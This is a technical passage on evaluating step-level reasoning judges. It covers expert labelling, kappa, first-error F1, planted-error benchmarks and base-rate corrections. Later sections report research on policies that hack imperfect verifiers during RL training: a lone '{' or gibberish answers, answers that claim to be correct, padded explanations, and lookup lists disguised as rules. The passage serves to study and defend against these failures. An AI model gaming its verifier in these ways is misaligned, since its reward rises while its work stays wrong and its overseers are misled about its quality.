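Evidence also helps the people who oversee the judge. A reviewer can open the page the judge found and check whether it supports the verdict, which is much easier than assessing a bare claim that the reasoning "looks right". Web pages change, so the log should contain the search query and the retrieved text as well as the address. But if the search turns up the published answer to the problem, the judge may start grading the steps by that answer, as Rahman and colleagues' model did.

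A judge can also run code to check a claim. The MathArena team let its jury do this, so a judge can test a doubtful identity on a few numbers. The language model chooses what to test, and the calculation is as reproducible as one in a rule-based judge.

### Where this judge earns its cost

A language-model judge costs more to run than a calculator, especially if it reasons before giving its verdict. Most of ThinkPRM's checks were between 1,000 and 5,000 tokens long, often much longer than the solutions themselves. The extra money is wasted on plain arithmetic and is better spent on finding mistakes that no rule anticipates.

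The simplest case is a misread question. A rule can compare the numbers in a solution with those in the question, but many misreadings don't change the numbers. If the question asks for unbroken pens and the solution counts broken ones, or if "20 of the pens" becomes "20 pens in each box", every number still appears in the question. A judge given the question can detect the change in meaning. This works best if the rubric explicitly covers misreadings, for example by having the judge restate what the question asks for before it reads the solution.

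Missing premises are harder to catch because the judge has to detect something that isn't there. Suppose the question gives 12 boxes and 20 broken pens but not the number of pens per box. A model assumes 15, writes "12 × 15 = 180; 180 − 20 = 160", and answers 160. Both equations are correct and the answer matches the reasoning, so the solution passes both arithmetic rules from Kim and colleagues' experiment. It should still fail because the question doesn't support the 15.

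VERA has a separate stage for such cases. The judge estimates how underspecified the task is (a, from 0 to 1) and how well the reasoning handles that (h, also from 0 to 1). If a is at least 0.4, the score changes by

penalty = a × min(2h − 1, 0)

The penalty is zero when h is 0.5 or more, so handling a gap well avoids a deduction but does not raise the score. Suppose the judge first rates the pens solution 8 out of 10, which VERA converts to (8 − 1)/9 = 0.78. With a = 0.9 and h = 0.1, the penalty is 0.9 × (−0.8) = −0.72, and the score falls to 0.06. If the solution had included "assuming 15 pens per box" and the judge had raised h to 0.7, the score would have stayed at 0.78.

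In Li and colleagues' tests, this stage added at most 3 percentage points, less than the search did. It helped most with writing code, where requirements are often incomplete. Both a and h are a model's rough judgments, and the formula makes them look more exact than they are. But if they are logged, a reviewer can see why a solution lost marks.

Rules help least with open-ended argument. A rule-based judge had to skip the remark that losing 20 pens was normal for a delivery of that size. A language-model judge can check whether anything in the question supports the remark, search for typical breakage rates, or determine that the answer doesn't depend on it. In a legal or medical argument, the judge also has to check whether the argument ignores an obvious objection.

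It is also hardest to find a standard for these tasks. When a question has no agreed answer, developers can't count how many continuations reach the right one, and they may have no single reference solution to compare with. That leaves rubrics, votes among models, and expert labels. A vote can show that a model's judgments are consistent, but only people can decide whether they want the judge to apply them. For open-ended work, a sensible first step is therefore to collect a few hundred expert labels, about as many as Mu and colleagues used to tune their prompts.

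## Measuring the judge against human judgement

Expert labels can show how often a judge is wrong, as long as nobody has used them to write its rubric, tune its prompt or train it. The procedure is the same whether the judge is a set of rules or a language model. Developers collect real chains of thought from the model whose reasoning they want to judge. At least two qualified people label the steps independently, without seeing the judge's verdicts, and the developers measure how well the labelers agree. The developers then run the judge on the same steps and count its mistakes separately for each type of error.

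### Labelling the steps

The sample needs many solutions with correct final answers, because an outcome check can't find errors in their reasoning. *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) contains 3,400 solutions to mathematics problems, half of them with correct answers. Experts found a wrong step in 3.5% of the correct-answer solutions to grade-school problems, and in 51.8% of those to the hardest set of olympiad-level problems.

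Someone also has to decide where each step begins. Zheng and colleagues had a language model mark the steps by inserting paragraph breaks. The model also changed the text in under 0.5% of cases, so they removed any solution whose final answer had changed. A program could catch every change to the text by comparing the two versions with spaces and line breaks removed.

The experts had doctoral-level knowledge of mathematics but hesitated over steps when they weren't sure how to solve the problem, so Zheng and colleagues gave them reference solutions. Three experts labelled each solution. If they disagreed, a fourth and, if needed, a fifth joined until three had given the same label. Zheng and colleagues discarded about 30% of the solutions, nearly all because no three experts agreed.

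Harder material takes much longer. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports more than 500 hours of work on 1,860 steps from olympiad proofs, including three rounds of review. That is about 16 minutes per step.

Labellers should finish their own labels before they discuss them. In *LSR-Ben* (Sun, Zhang et al., 2026), a test of scientific and logical reasoning, labellers who disagreed read each other's reasons and could change their minds over two rounds. Discussion probably makes the final labels better, but agreement measured afterwards no longer shows how hard the task was. Developers should therefore keep the first labels and compute agreement from those.

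Recording the type of each error also helps, because a judge can be good at catching one type and poor at another. Lee and Hockenmaier examined published results and found that, on a test of commonsense reasoning, a judge's skill at checking steps against the source material was only weakly related to its skill at checking inferences. But on a mathematics test, judges that were good at spotting contradictions were usually also good at spotting missing premises.

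### How well people agree

Raw agreement between two labellers can look impressive when errors are rare. Suppose A and B label the same 1,000 steps and each marks 50 as wrong.

| | B marks wrong | B marks right |
|---|---|---|
| A marks wrong | 30 | 20 |
| A marks right | 20 | 930 |

They agree on 960 steps, or 96%. But two people who each marked 50 steps at random would agree on about 90.5%, since 0.05 × 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.905. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

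κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Here κ = (0.96 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905) = 0.58, so the two labellers achieved a little over half of the possible agreement beyond chance. The value isn't higher because they agreed on only 30 of the 70 steps in the table that at least one of them marked as wrong.

A lower percentage of agreement can go with a higher kappa. For *MedPRMBench*, a test of medical reasoning (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), physicians labelled steps from chains that contained deliberate errors. They agreed on 84.7% of the steps, and κ was 0.69. Chance agreement was therefore about 51%, lower than in the example with A and B because wrong steps were much more common.

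Kappa also depends on what the labellers had to do. *Time to REFLECT* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) reports κ = 0.86 between two people who checked records of research agents. They knew which fault an editor had planted and only had to confirm that it was there. People who had to find the faults unaided would probably agree less.

The judge's score is easier to interpret alongside the agreement between people. If A and B agree with each other at κ = 0.58, a judge that agrees with each of them at about 0.58 is doing roughly as well as a third labeller. This comparison matters most for hard problems. Among the solutions that ProcessBench kept, the first three experts all agreed on 95.9% of the error-free grade-school solutions, but on only 47.8% of the flawed solutions in the hardest set. Some of a judge's apparent mistakes on such items may be errors in the experts' labels.

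### Finding the first wrong step

In ProcessBench, the judge names only the earliest wrong step, or reports that there is none, so steps that rely on an earlier error don't need labels. In the pens solution, "12 × 15 = 170; 170 − 10 = 160", the judge should name the first step. A judge that names the second has found a real mistake, 20 misread as 10, but gets no credit.

The score combines two accuracies. Let E be the share of flawed solutions in which the judge names exactly the right step, and C the share of sound solutions that it passes. The score, called F1, is their harmonic mean:

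F1 = 2 × E × C / (E + C)

A judge that passes 95% of sound solutions but locates only 40% of errors gets 56%, whereas a simple average would give it 67.5%. A judge that approves everything gets zero. (This differs from the more familiar F1, which combines precision and recall.)

The latest ProcessBench scores come from Sun and colleagues, who also ran the same judges on their own test, which covers biology, physics, chemistry, computer science and five kinds of logic. Three of the four judges in the table are general language models that reasoned at length before answering. The fourth is a process reward model trained on mathematics.

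| Judge | ProcessBench | LSR-Ben, average of nine fields |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 84.4 | 64.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 81.0 | 56.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 80.1 | 58.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 78.3 | 37.4 |

The four judges score similarly on mathematics but differ widely in other subjects, so a developer who used ProcessBench scores to pick a judge for chemistry or law could choose badly. These judges predate the strongest models of late 2026, which may well score higher.

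Sun and colleagues also broke down the results by type of error, with extended reasoning turned off. Four leading process reward models missed the first wrong step in 53% of flawed solutions on average, compared with 27% for four general language models. The language models were somewhat more likely to flag a sound step before the first wrong one (29% against 23%). GPT-5.5 did this in 42% of flawed solutions. It missed only 11% of statements that contradicted the question, but 43% of calculation errors, which a rule-based judge is well suited to catch.

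The same judge can get very different scores depending on the task. On Hard2Verify, GPT-5 scored 89.5 for judging whether a whole solution was free of errors, 85.8 for judging each step, and 69.7 for naming the first wrong step. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 73.4, 60.4 and 39.3 on the same tasks. A judge's score on whole solutions is therefore weak evidence that it can tell a reviewer where to look.

The proofs in Hard2Verify contain some subtle errors. One solution includes the claim that every root of r^k + … + r − k = 0 other than r = 1 has an absolute value below 1. For k = 2, the equation is (r − 1)(r + 2) = 0, which has −2 as a root. The proof rules out other roots whose absolute value is exactly 1, but does not address roots with larger absolute values.

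*Reasoning Jury* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on the labelled steps. With the original prompt, GPT-5.4 scored 85.3, no better than GPT-5 had. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 73.7 with a longer prompt. About 82% of the steps it flagged were wrong, but it found only 62.5% of the wrong steps. Reviewers who checked only the steps it flagged would waste little time on false alarms but miss more than a third of the errors.

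### Tests with planted errors

Because human labels are slow to collect, many researchers insert an error into a sound chain. They then know where the error is without labelling every step.

*C²-Faith* (Mittal and Arike, 2026) took 450 chains from PRM800K in which people had approved every step. A language model then replaced one step near the middle of each chain with a plausible version that didn't follow from the earlier steps. The test covers whether steps follow and whether any are missing. Despite its name, it does not examine what computation produced the answer.

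| Measure | GPT-4.1 | DeepSeek-V3.1 | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flags the planted step, given only the steps before it | 82.7% | 94.7% | 92.0% |
| Flags the original step in the same place | 11.4% | 29.6% | 10.4% |
| Locates the planted step in the whole chain | 57.6% | 55.8% | 68.0% |
| Flags an error in the untouched chain | 54.9% | 49.3% | 40.4% |

No judge was best on every measure. DeepSeek-V3.1 recognised the most planted steps when it saw them one at a time, but located the fewest in whole chains. It also flagged so many sound steps that its lead in the first row means little. o4-mini scores highest on both tasks when false flags are subtracted from correct ones.

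The last row is the most worrying for anyone who plans to judge whole chains, because every judge found fault with at least four in ten chains that people had approved in full. A long chain gives a judge more places to raise a false alarm. Some of the flags may be right, though, since the people who labelled PRM800K also made mistakes.

All three judges overrated completeness. Mittal and Arike deleted between 10% and 70% of the middle steps and had the judges rate the chain's completeness from 0 to 4. With 70% of those steps deleted, the judges' average ratings were 2.95, 3.29 and 2.91, compared with 2.17 from a reference grader that could see what was missing. More than half of each judge's ratings were still 3 or 4. A chain with gaps can read smoothly, and the judges seem to have mistaken this for completeness. The judges were models from 2025, and newer ones may do better, but completeness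 should be tested separately.

*Time to REFLECT* applies the same idea to agents that search the web and write reports. A language model planted one fault in each of 472 records or reports, and two people checked the results. The judge scored the original and the altered version separately, and succeeded only if the original got a higher score. The best overall success rates were 45.7% for faults in reasoning, 54.5% for tool use, and 47.5% for the final report.

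A judge fails if it gives both versions the same score, such as 8 out of 10, so a figure below 50% doesn't mean that it did worse than a coin toss. The figures do show that a single score for a long record often doesn't reflect a local fault. The ranking of the judges also depended on the type of fault. GPT-OSS-120B was the best judge of reasoning at 45.7% but scored 27.3% on tool use, while Claude Opus 4.7 scored 19.3% on reasoning and 53.0% on tool use.

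On faults in reasoning, GPT-5.4 improved from 37.1% to 55.7% when it scored individual steps instead of whole records, and Gemini 3.1 Pro improved from 24.1% to 55.4%. Judging one piece at a time also helped both models on reports. Scoring whole records still worked better for a few faults that only show up in context, such as drifting off topic.

### Rules and language models on the same records

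*trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) compared the two kinds of judge directly, using records of a customer-service agent that handles refund requests. Each record contains the agent's tool calls, their results, short notes of its thinking and its reply to the customer. The judges are assessing actions as well as reasoning text, so the percentages are a poor guide to how well they would judge a mathematical argument.

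A script that always follows the procedure produced 100 clean records. A program then made 300 faulty records, 50 of each of six types, by changing one step in a correct run. The rule engine applies eight rules, one of which is that the agent must not issue a refund before confirming eligibility. Two of the three language-model judges use Qwen2.5 14B. One is instructed to check every step, and the other is given only the request and the reply. The third judge uses Llama 3.1 8B and also checks every step.

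| Fault | Rules | 14B, all steps | 14B, reply only | 8B, all steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looks up the order again instead of the refund policy | 0% | 100% | 34% | 100% |
| Requests the policy for an invented product | 100% | 100% | 34% | 94% |
| Skips the eligibility check | 100% | 100% | 74% | 100% |
| Refunds the wrong amount | 100% | 100% | 76% | 100% |
| Stops too early | 100% | 96% | 100% | 100% |
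| Adds an invented promise to the reply | 0% | 18% | 50% | 100% |
| *Clean records flagged* | 0% | 0% | 33% | 100% |

The rule engine caught every fault of four types and none of the other two, because no rule specifies the order of the tool calls or covers the wording of the reply. The last row, which shows that the engine flagged none of the clean records, is less informative because the script that wrote them produces records that satisfy all eight rules.

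Mohammadi later wrote a ninth rule that requires the exact sequence of calls used by the script. It caught all 50 repeated order lookups and flagged no clean records. But in a separate trial, Qwen2.5 14B handled 60 requests itself, and the original checks passed 47 of these episodes. The new rule flagged 27 of the 47, mostly because the agent had passed the case to a human more than once or without checking eligibility. Whether those are faults is debatable, since passing a case on moves no money. The rule treated one correct way of working as the only one. A looser version that allowed extra calls still flagged 17 episodes.

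The language models' columns can't be interpreted without the last row. Llama 3.1 8B flagged 397 of the 400 records, including every clean one, so its verdict carried almost no information. From the other rows alone, it seems to be the best judge in the table.

The reply-only judge is a subtler case. For the first four faults in the table, the reply is identical to the one in the correct run, so this judge can't possibly detect them. It still flagged 34% to 76% of them, because it distrusted many of the replies anyway. Mohammadi exposes this by pairing each faulty record with the correct run it came from:

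paired discrimination = share of faulty records flagged − share of their correct originals flagged

The result is exactly zero for those four faults and 0.16 for the invented promise, even though the judge flagged half of the faulty records. The step-checking judge reaches 1.00 on all four faults that leave the reply unchanged. Developers can compute the same quantity for reasoning steps whenever they plant errors in sound chains.

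The step-checking judge caught 18% of the invented promises, but this figure should also be read with caution because the program had used only four different sentences for them. The judge caught the one about a voucher all eight times and the other three once in 42 attempts. Fifty examples of a fault may amount to far fewer if they share the same few wordings.

Both language models are small and dated, and a stronger one might well check promises against the record. The comparison is still useful for the kinds of failure it reveals. People could predict the rule engine's two blind spots by reading its code. The step-checking judge's instructions forbade unsupported claims in the reply, but nobody could have known from reading them that it would let most of those claims through.

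### When wrong steps are rare

Test sets usually contain far more errors than ordinary output. About 42% of the steps in Hard2Verify are wrong, while the share in everyday use might be nearer 5%. That difference would greatly change the same judge's measured performance.

Take 1,000 steps of which 50 are wrong. The judge catches 90% of the wrong steps and falsely flags 10% of the right ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
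|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong steps | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Right steps | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 140 | 860 | 1,000 |

The judge flags 140 steps, of which 45 are wrong. Its precision, the share of flagged steps that are wrong, is therefore 45/140, or 32%. On a test set with the same mix as Hard2Verify, the same judge would have a precision of 87%, because a smaller share of the steps would be right and open to false alarms. A reviewer who expected 87% and found that about two flags in three were mistaken might soon stop reading the flags carefully.

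Developers should report the two error rates because, unlike precision, they don't depend on how common errors are. When errors are rare, the false-flag rate has the larger effect on precision. Mohammadi's step-checking judge flagged none of 100 clean records, but a sample of that size can't rule out a true false-flag rate of 3.6%. If 5% of records were faulty, precision would be 100% with no false flags and 55% with a false-flag rate of 3.6%.

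The raw count is also misleading as an estimate of how many steps are wrong. The judge flagged 14%, nearly three times the true 5%. If p is the true share, the judge's flags come from two sources:

flagged share = catch rate × p + false-flag rate × (1 − p)

Solving for p gives

p = (flagged share − false-flag rate) / (catch rate − false-flag rate)

With the numbers above, p = (0.14 − 0.10) / (0.90 − 0.10) = 0.04 / 0.80 = 0.05, which is the true 5%. Epidemiologists use the same correction for imperfect diagnostic tests.

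The result is sensitive to the measured rates. If the false-flag rate were 8%, the same 14% would imply that 7.3% of steps were wrong. At 12%, it would imply 2.6%. A developer therefore needs enough labelled right steps to measure the false-flag rate precisely, as well as enough wrong ones. If the judge flags right and wrong steps almost equally often, as Llama 3.1 8B did, the denominator is close to zero and no correction can help. The formula also gives only the total, so a reviewer can't use it to find which 45 of the 140 flags are right.

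The developer must measure both rates on material like the output they will be applied to. Suppose the judge catches nearly all calculation errors but few missing premises. If a new model makes fewer calculation errors, the overall catch rate will fall, and the formula will underestimate how many steps are wrong. Keeping a separate catch rate for each type of error makes this easier to notice.

### What can make the measurement misleading

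**Labels from another model.** If a language model writes the answer key, the test measures agreement with that model. The completeness ratings in C²-Faith have this weakness, because GPT-4.1 produced the reference ratings and was also one of the judges. GPT-4.1 had an advantage when producing the references, because it was given the deleted steps. When it acted as a judge, its average ratings were further from the references than o4-mini's, so there is no sign of strong favouritism. But nobody has shown that people would give the same ratings as the references.

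Language models can also influence labels that appear to come from humans. In MedPRMBench, 86 physicians reviewed the planted errors, but Zheng, Wang and colleagues accepted a physician's correction only if at least two of three language models supported it. They excluded 1,600 of 14,982 cases under this rule. This may have removed some human mistakes, but it also removed cases in which an expert and the models disagreed. Those cases are the most likely to show where a language-model judge goes wrong, so the excluded cases may be more valuable for oversight than the rest.

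Easy test items can inflate a judge's score. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B scored 78.3 on ProcessBench but 37.3 when it had to find the first wrong step in Hard2Verify's proofs. Pandit and colleagues found that the weaker judges passed nearly every step. Wang, Singh and colleagues left ProcessBench out of their own evaluation because its solutions are short, with average lengths of about five to nine steps. Discarding items on which experts disagree also makes a test easier. Developers could keep those items in a separate group and report the judge's results on both groups.

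Planted errors may be too easy as well. In C²-Faith, all three judges recognised 80% of the altered steps. o4-mini caught at least 93% of the edits that changed only a number or an operator, but 81% of a small group of freer rewrites. The steps it missed tended to contain fewer mathematical symbols, so the test may overstate how well it would judge an argument in prose.

**Planted errors can differ from the agent's own.** In Mohammadi's trial with a real agent, a rerun of the step-checking judge caught 44 of the 50 planted early stops, but only 6 of the 13 episodes in which the agent itself stopped too early. The 7 it missed ended with a reply that read like a solution, whereas the planted ones all ended with a promise to get back to the customer. The comparison rests on small numbers.

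The errors in ProcessBench are real rather than planted, but they come from 2024 Qwen and Llama models. A stronger model makes fewer arithmetic errors, and more of its errors may be like the false claim about the roots, which sounds like a routine fact. Whenever the model changes, people need to label a fresh sample of its reasoning. Training against the judge changes the model continually, so the judge's accuracy on a fixed set of labelled steps poorly predicts its accuracy during training.

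## Finding out what a model learns from the judge

A fixed test contains mistakes that models made before anyone trained them against the judge. During training, the policy makes many attempts at each problem, and whenever the judge accepts a bad one, attempts like it become more common. Suppose the policy solves a hard problem in 5% of honest attempts, while the judge accepts a lone "{" as the answer 35% of the time. The judge could still score very well on a test set of ordinary solutions, which would contain no such answer. But once the policy has produced "{" a few times, training will make it more common, because it gets seven times as much reward on average as an honest attempt.

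Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, describe this process with two numbers. (RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the kind that DeepSeek used for DeepSeek-R1-Zero.) Let p be the share of responses that the judge accepts, and q the share of those accepted responses that are wrong. If the judge never rejects a correct response, then

share of correct responses = p × (1 − q)

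The average reward is p, so it doesn't depend on q. If p rises from 60% to 70% while q rises from 30% to 50%, the average reward goes up by 10 points, but the share of correct responses falls from 42% to 35%. An increase in q can also lead to further increases, because wrong responses influence each update in proportion to their share of the accepted responses.

Moya and colleagues showed how far reward can diverge from correctness, using a small model that had to replace a sequence of digits according to given rules. The judge checked only the last two digits, and each prompt contained a hint with a wrong beginning and the right ending. After training, the judge accepted 99.4% of the responses, but only 2.2% were correct. They had built the task to be easy to hack, so a gap this large may not be typical.

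### Random errors and errors a policy can exploit

Researchers disagree about how much a judge's errors matter in training. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) describes two accounts. In one, training tolerates wrong acceptances, and any hacking comes from the base model. In the other, training amplifies wrong acceptances. In *Checking the Checkers*, Gupta and Joshi (2026) reviewed 58 studies and found that most of the conflict disappears once random errors are separated from errors that depend on something in the response.

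Take random errors first. Let a be the rate at which the judge accepts wrong responses, and b the rate at which it rejects right ones. A wrong response then earns a on average, and a right one earns 1 − b. The difference is

J = 1 − a − b

With a = 10% and b = 20%, J is 0.7. GRPO responds only to differences in reward between attempts at the same problem, so random errors weaken the learning signal to 70% of its strength without changing its direction. The policy learns nothing if J is zero and learns to be wrong if J is negative.

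Policies can tolerate a lot of this noise, but the amount varies. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi report, Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on a mathematics test although the rewards for 40% of the questions had been reversed, compared with 75.9% without noise. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% were reversed. In another study, reversing the rewards of 10% of individual attempts lowered scores by 3.0 to 4.7 points.

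Errors that the policy can trigger do far more damage. In arithmetic experiments, researchers made a judge accept any response that contained a particular word. Accuracy ended at 0.6% when the word was "python" and stalled at 64.3% when it was "Certainly", compared with 85.6% under a correct judge. When a trigger worked only half the time, the policy never exploited it. The damage depended on how much more reward the trigger brought than the policy's other attempts and how often the policy already used it by chance.

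A model can also learn habits from wrongful rejections. Gupta and Joshi mention a policy that learned to answer in Chinese because the checker rejected correct answers in English. This didn't harm the mathematics, but the developers had not meant to reward the use of Chinese.

### When fine-tuning the judge made training worse

The best comparison of rules and language models as sources of reward concerns final answers rather than steps. In *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), the judge decides whether a model's answer matches a reference answer. Huang and colleagues first tested judges on 8,000 responses to mathematics problems, which GPT-4o had labelled. Two people independently labelled 1,000 examples and agreed closely with GPT-4o (an average kappa of 0.93).

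Three widely used rule-based judges had a precision above 99%, meaning nearly every answer they accepted was right. Their average recall was only 86%, so they rejected about one right answer in seven. For example, rules can fail to match "180 minutes" with "3 hours". Recall was lower for stronger models because they solve problems that weaker models can't, and the rules more often misjudge the complicated answers to those problems. A rule-based judge that worked well for one model may therefore fail to reward some of its successor's best work.

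Huang and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-7B with different judges. In two of the runs, a small language model rechecked every answer the rules had rejected. One run used the model as released, and the other used a version they had fine-tuned to judge answers more accurately.

| Judge in the reward | Precision and recall on answers the rules rejected | Best average score on six mathematics tests | Hacking |
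|---|---|---|---|
| Rules only | – | 55.0 | none seen |
| Rules, then off-the-shelf model | 0.68 and 0.49 | 57.3 | none seen |
| Rules, then fine-tuned model | 0.73 and 0.62 | 55.6 | from about step 450 |

Although the fine-tuned judge did better on the fixed test, it did worse in training. After about 450 steps, the reward it gave rose sharply, but GPT-4o's assessment of the same policy did not. That assessment then fell steeply, and the run collapsed. The policy had learned to submit a single character such as "{" or long stretches of gibberish. The 55.6 in the table comes from the best checkpoint and does not reflect the collapse, so comparisons of judges should also include the final score.

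Huang and colleagues wrote 13 types of bad answer and tried them on 471 problems to see how easily other judges could be fooled. The off-the-shelf model that had worked well in training accepted lone symbols as correct 23.6% of the time, compared with 29.5% for the fine-tuned version. They suspect that their policy was too weak to find the flaw. If so, the training run succeeded partly by luck, and the same judge might fail with a stronger policy.

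Judges that gave a verdict directly were harder to fool than judges that reasoned first. xVerify-3B, one of the direct judges, accepted answers consisting of a single symbol 0.2% of the time. It accepted answers that began by claiming to be correct just as rarely, while the fine-tuned reasoning judge accepted them 35% of the time. When Huang and colleagues used xVerify-3B in training, the reward it gave stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's assessment throughout. They suggest that a bad answer has more opportunity to influence a judge that writes before deciding.

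This is a reason to consider direct verdicts in training, but not to trust them. The judges also differed in training data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning. Gupta and Joshi cite another experiment in which policies exploited a judge that gave yes-or-no verdicts in 5 of 10 runs, mostly by submitting empty answers.

Bigger judges are usually harder to fool, but not always. Across all 13 types of bad answer, the average success rate was 1.2% against Qwen2.5-72B and 12.0% against its mathematics version. Another study in Gupta and Joshi's survey used symbols and stock openings such as "Thought Process:" and reports success rates of 66.8% against Qwen2.5-72B, 14.6% against GPT-4o and 6.0% against o1. The two rates for Qwen2.5-72B presumably differ so much because the studies used different tricks and gave the judge different instructions. These judges are all old by late-2026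 standards, and developers need to measure the rate for their own judge with their own prompt.

The search for nonsense that the judge accepts works the same way for steps, and a step judge often has the harder task because it has no reference to compare each step with. Rules probably have low recall on steps too, since a valid step can take even more forms than a right answer. But they don't keep their high precision, because they check less of what matters. A program that finds 160 equal to 160 has checked everything an answer judge needs to, whereas the arithmetic rule that accepts "170 − 10 = 160" in the pens problem has checked only part of what makes the step right.

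### Training against weakened copies of an exact checker

Huang and colleagues had to use GPT-4o as a proxy for the truth. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) used a task in which a program can compute the true score of a stated reason exactly. They trained policies against weakened versions of that program and recorded the true score of every attempt without using it in the reward.

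The task is to explain the decisions of a gate, a small program that allows or blocks an AI agent's actions. The gate considers ten features, such as the tool, the destination and the user's role. There are only 124,416 possible combinations, so a program can go through all of them and find every smallest set of features that guarantees a given decision. The policy explains a decision in words, another program extracts the features it cites, and the exact checker computes

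- precision P, the share of the cited features that belong to at least one of those smallest sets
- recall R, the share of a smallest set that the explanation cites, taking the set that it covers best
- score = 2 × P × R / (P + R), minus penalties for excessive length or for stating the wrong decision.

The checker compares the explanation with the gate's real reasons. It therefore measures correctness, not faithfulness.

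Suppose the gate blocks a message because it contains private data, goes outside the company and comes from someone who isn't an administrator. The table compares the exact checker with three weakened ones. The sufficiency check tests whether the cited features guarantee the decision. The recall check drops precision from the formula, and the decision check ignores the reasons.

| Features cited | Exact score | Sufficiency | Recall only | Decision only |
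|---|---|---|---|---|
| The three that matter | 1.00 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Those three and five others | 0.55 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| One of the three | 0.50 | below 1 | 0.33 | 1 |

Arunkumar and colleagues call a checker optimistic if it scores explanations above their true value on average, and pessimistic if it scores them below. All three weakened checkers in the table are optimistic, but optimism is harmful only if it changes which explanations score best. A checker that added 0.1 to every score would be optimistic but harmless, because training compares attempts with one another. The sufficiency check, by contrast, gives full marks to any explanation that lists everything, which any policy can learn to do.

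They started with a 4-billion-parameter model that already scored 0.731 on gates kept out of training, and trained it for 150 steps against each checker. Where the table gives two figures, each comes from a separate run.

| Checker in the reward | Exact score after training | Features cited, early and late in training | Steps that taught nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0.838, 0.905 | 5.3 to 3.9, 4.0 to 3.8 | 11, 24 |
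| Sufficiency | 0.667, 0.639 | 6.0 to 7.5, 5.1 to 8.6 | 68, 51 |
| Recall only | 0.692 | 6.1 to 7.4 | 75 |
| Decision only | 0.714 | 6.2 to 4.6 | 137 |
| Exact, with 15% random errors in reading each feature | 0.678, 0.648 | 5.8 to 4.3, 3.9 to 4.5 | 0, 0 |
| Exact, for an out-of-date gate | 0.875, 0.840 | 5.0 to 3.3, 4.1 to 4.5 | 16, 4 |
| Exact, with a language model reading the features | 0.865 | 5.3 to 4.2 | 26 |

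When trained with the sufficiency check as its reward, the policy learned to pad its explanations. In one run, its final explanations scored 0.940 on the sufficiency check but only 0.667 on the exact checker. A developer who saw only the reward would have considered the run a success. The policy also learned to pad when trained with the recall check, where its final explanations scored 0.974 against a true score of 0.692.

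The decision check failed in another way. Nearly every attempt stated the right decision, so in 137 of 150 steps all the attempts in a group earned 1. GRPO had nothing to reinforce in those steps because no attempt scored above average. A reward that is already at its maximum can't help a developer improve a model's reasoning, even if the model doesn't exploit it.

Two of the results suggest that a model can learn well from an inaccurate judge. The out-of-date gate lacked one rule, and the checker built on it scored the explanations more than 0.3 too low in both runs. It still ranked them almost correctly, and the policy did about as well as with the exact checker. The language model, Claude Haiku, also caused no measurable harm. But it only identified the features that each explanation cited, and code then computed the score, so this single run provides little evidence about judges that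 decide for themselves whether a reason is good.

Arunkumar and colleagues looked for a measurement that would predict these outcomes before training. They wrote explanations of known quality, including padded and irrelevant ones, and had each checker compare them in pairs. The selection error is the share of pairs in which the checker prefers the worse explanation, counting a tie as half. It was 0.504 for the decision check, no better than a coin toss, and 0.208 for the sufficiency check. They then fitted a simple relation to the results:

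damage ≈ β × s × u

Here, damage is the exact score lost compared with training on the exact checker, s is the selection error, and u is the share of training steps that taught the policy something. The factor β was 1.81 for optimistic checkers and 0.77 for pessimistic ones. With s = 0.2 and u = 0.6, the damage would be about 0.22 for an optimistic checker and 0.09 for a pessimistic one. Pessimistic errors waste some of the training signal, while optimistic errors can train the policy toward a wrong target.

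The direction of these effects is better established than their size. Arunkumar and colleagues repeated the sufficiency experiment ten times with other software, settings and models. The policy always ended below the one trained on the exact checker, and by a clear margin in seven cases. But the loss was between 0.017 and 0.096, compared with 0.218 originally, and they couldn't explain why it was smaller. Optimistic checkers again did more damage, this time by a factor of 3.2 (uncertainty range 1.0 to 10.5). When they gave one model more preliminary training, an insignificant loss of 0.017 became a clear one of 0.087, so a test with a weak policy can make a bad judge look safe.

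### Policies can hack fixed rules too

Fixed rules are hard to pass with gibberish, but a policy can exploit whatever they don't check. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026), a model sees descriptions of trains, some heading east and some west, and has to find a logical rule that explains the difference, such as "trains with a red car go east". The judge runs the model's rule on the same trains and checks whether it labels every train correctly.

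A list that says "train0 goes east, train1 goes west" passes this check without explaining anything. Helff and colleagues therefore built a stricter judge that renames all the trains and cars before running the rule. The red-car rule still works, but the list fails because no train is named train0 anymore. They trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model, one with each judge, and tracked both scores.

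With the weaker judge in the reward, both judges' scores rose together until about step 250. Then the weaker judge's score kept rising while the stricter judge's levelled off, and after 500 steps they were about 3.5 points apart on a ten-point scale. With the stricter judge in the reward, the gap stayed near zero. The two runs were otherwise identical, so the missing check must have caused the hacking.

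Some released models use the same trick. GPT-5 Nano used it on 184 of the 250 hardest tasks. GPT-5 Mini never used it at its lowest reasoning setting but used it on more than 80 of 1,000 tasks at its highest, so extra reasoning sometimes went into finding a shortcut. Some of GPT-5's answers disguised the list as a rule by using a long chain of "or" conditions that each named a particular car. Models that Helff and colleagues believe had no training of this kind never used the trick. The researchers can only presume how the closed models were trained, so the two training runs are the stronger evidence.

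Rules have an advantage once someone has found the flaw. Helff and colleagues could describe it exactly and fix it with a small change to the code, and anyone can confirm that the old trick no longer works. Developers can also look for such flaws before training. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (Ray, 2026) proposes testing the judge with many deliberately bad inputs. This can reveal, for example, that a judge of programs accepts printed output as proof that a program works.

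### Rewards for individual steps

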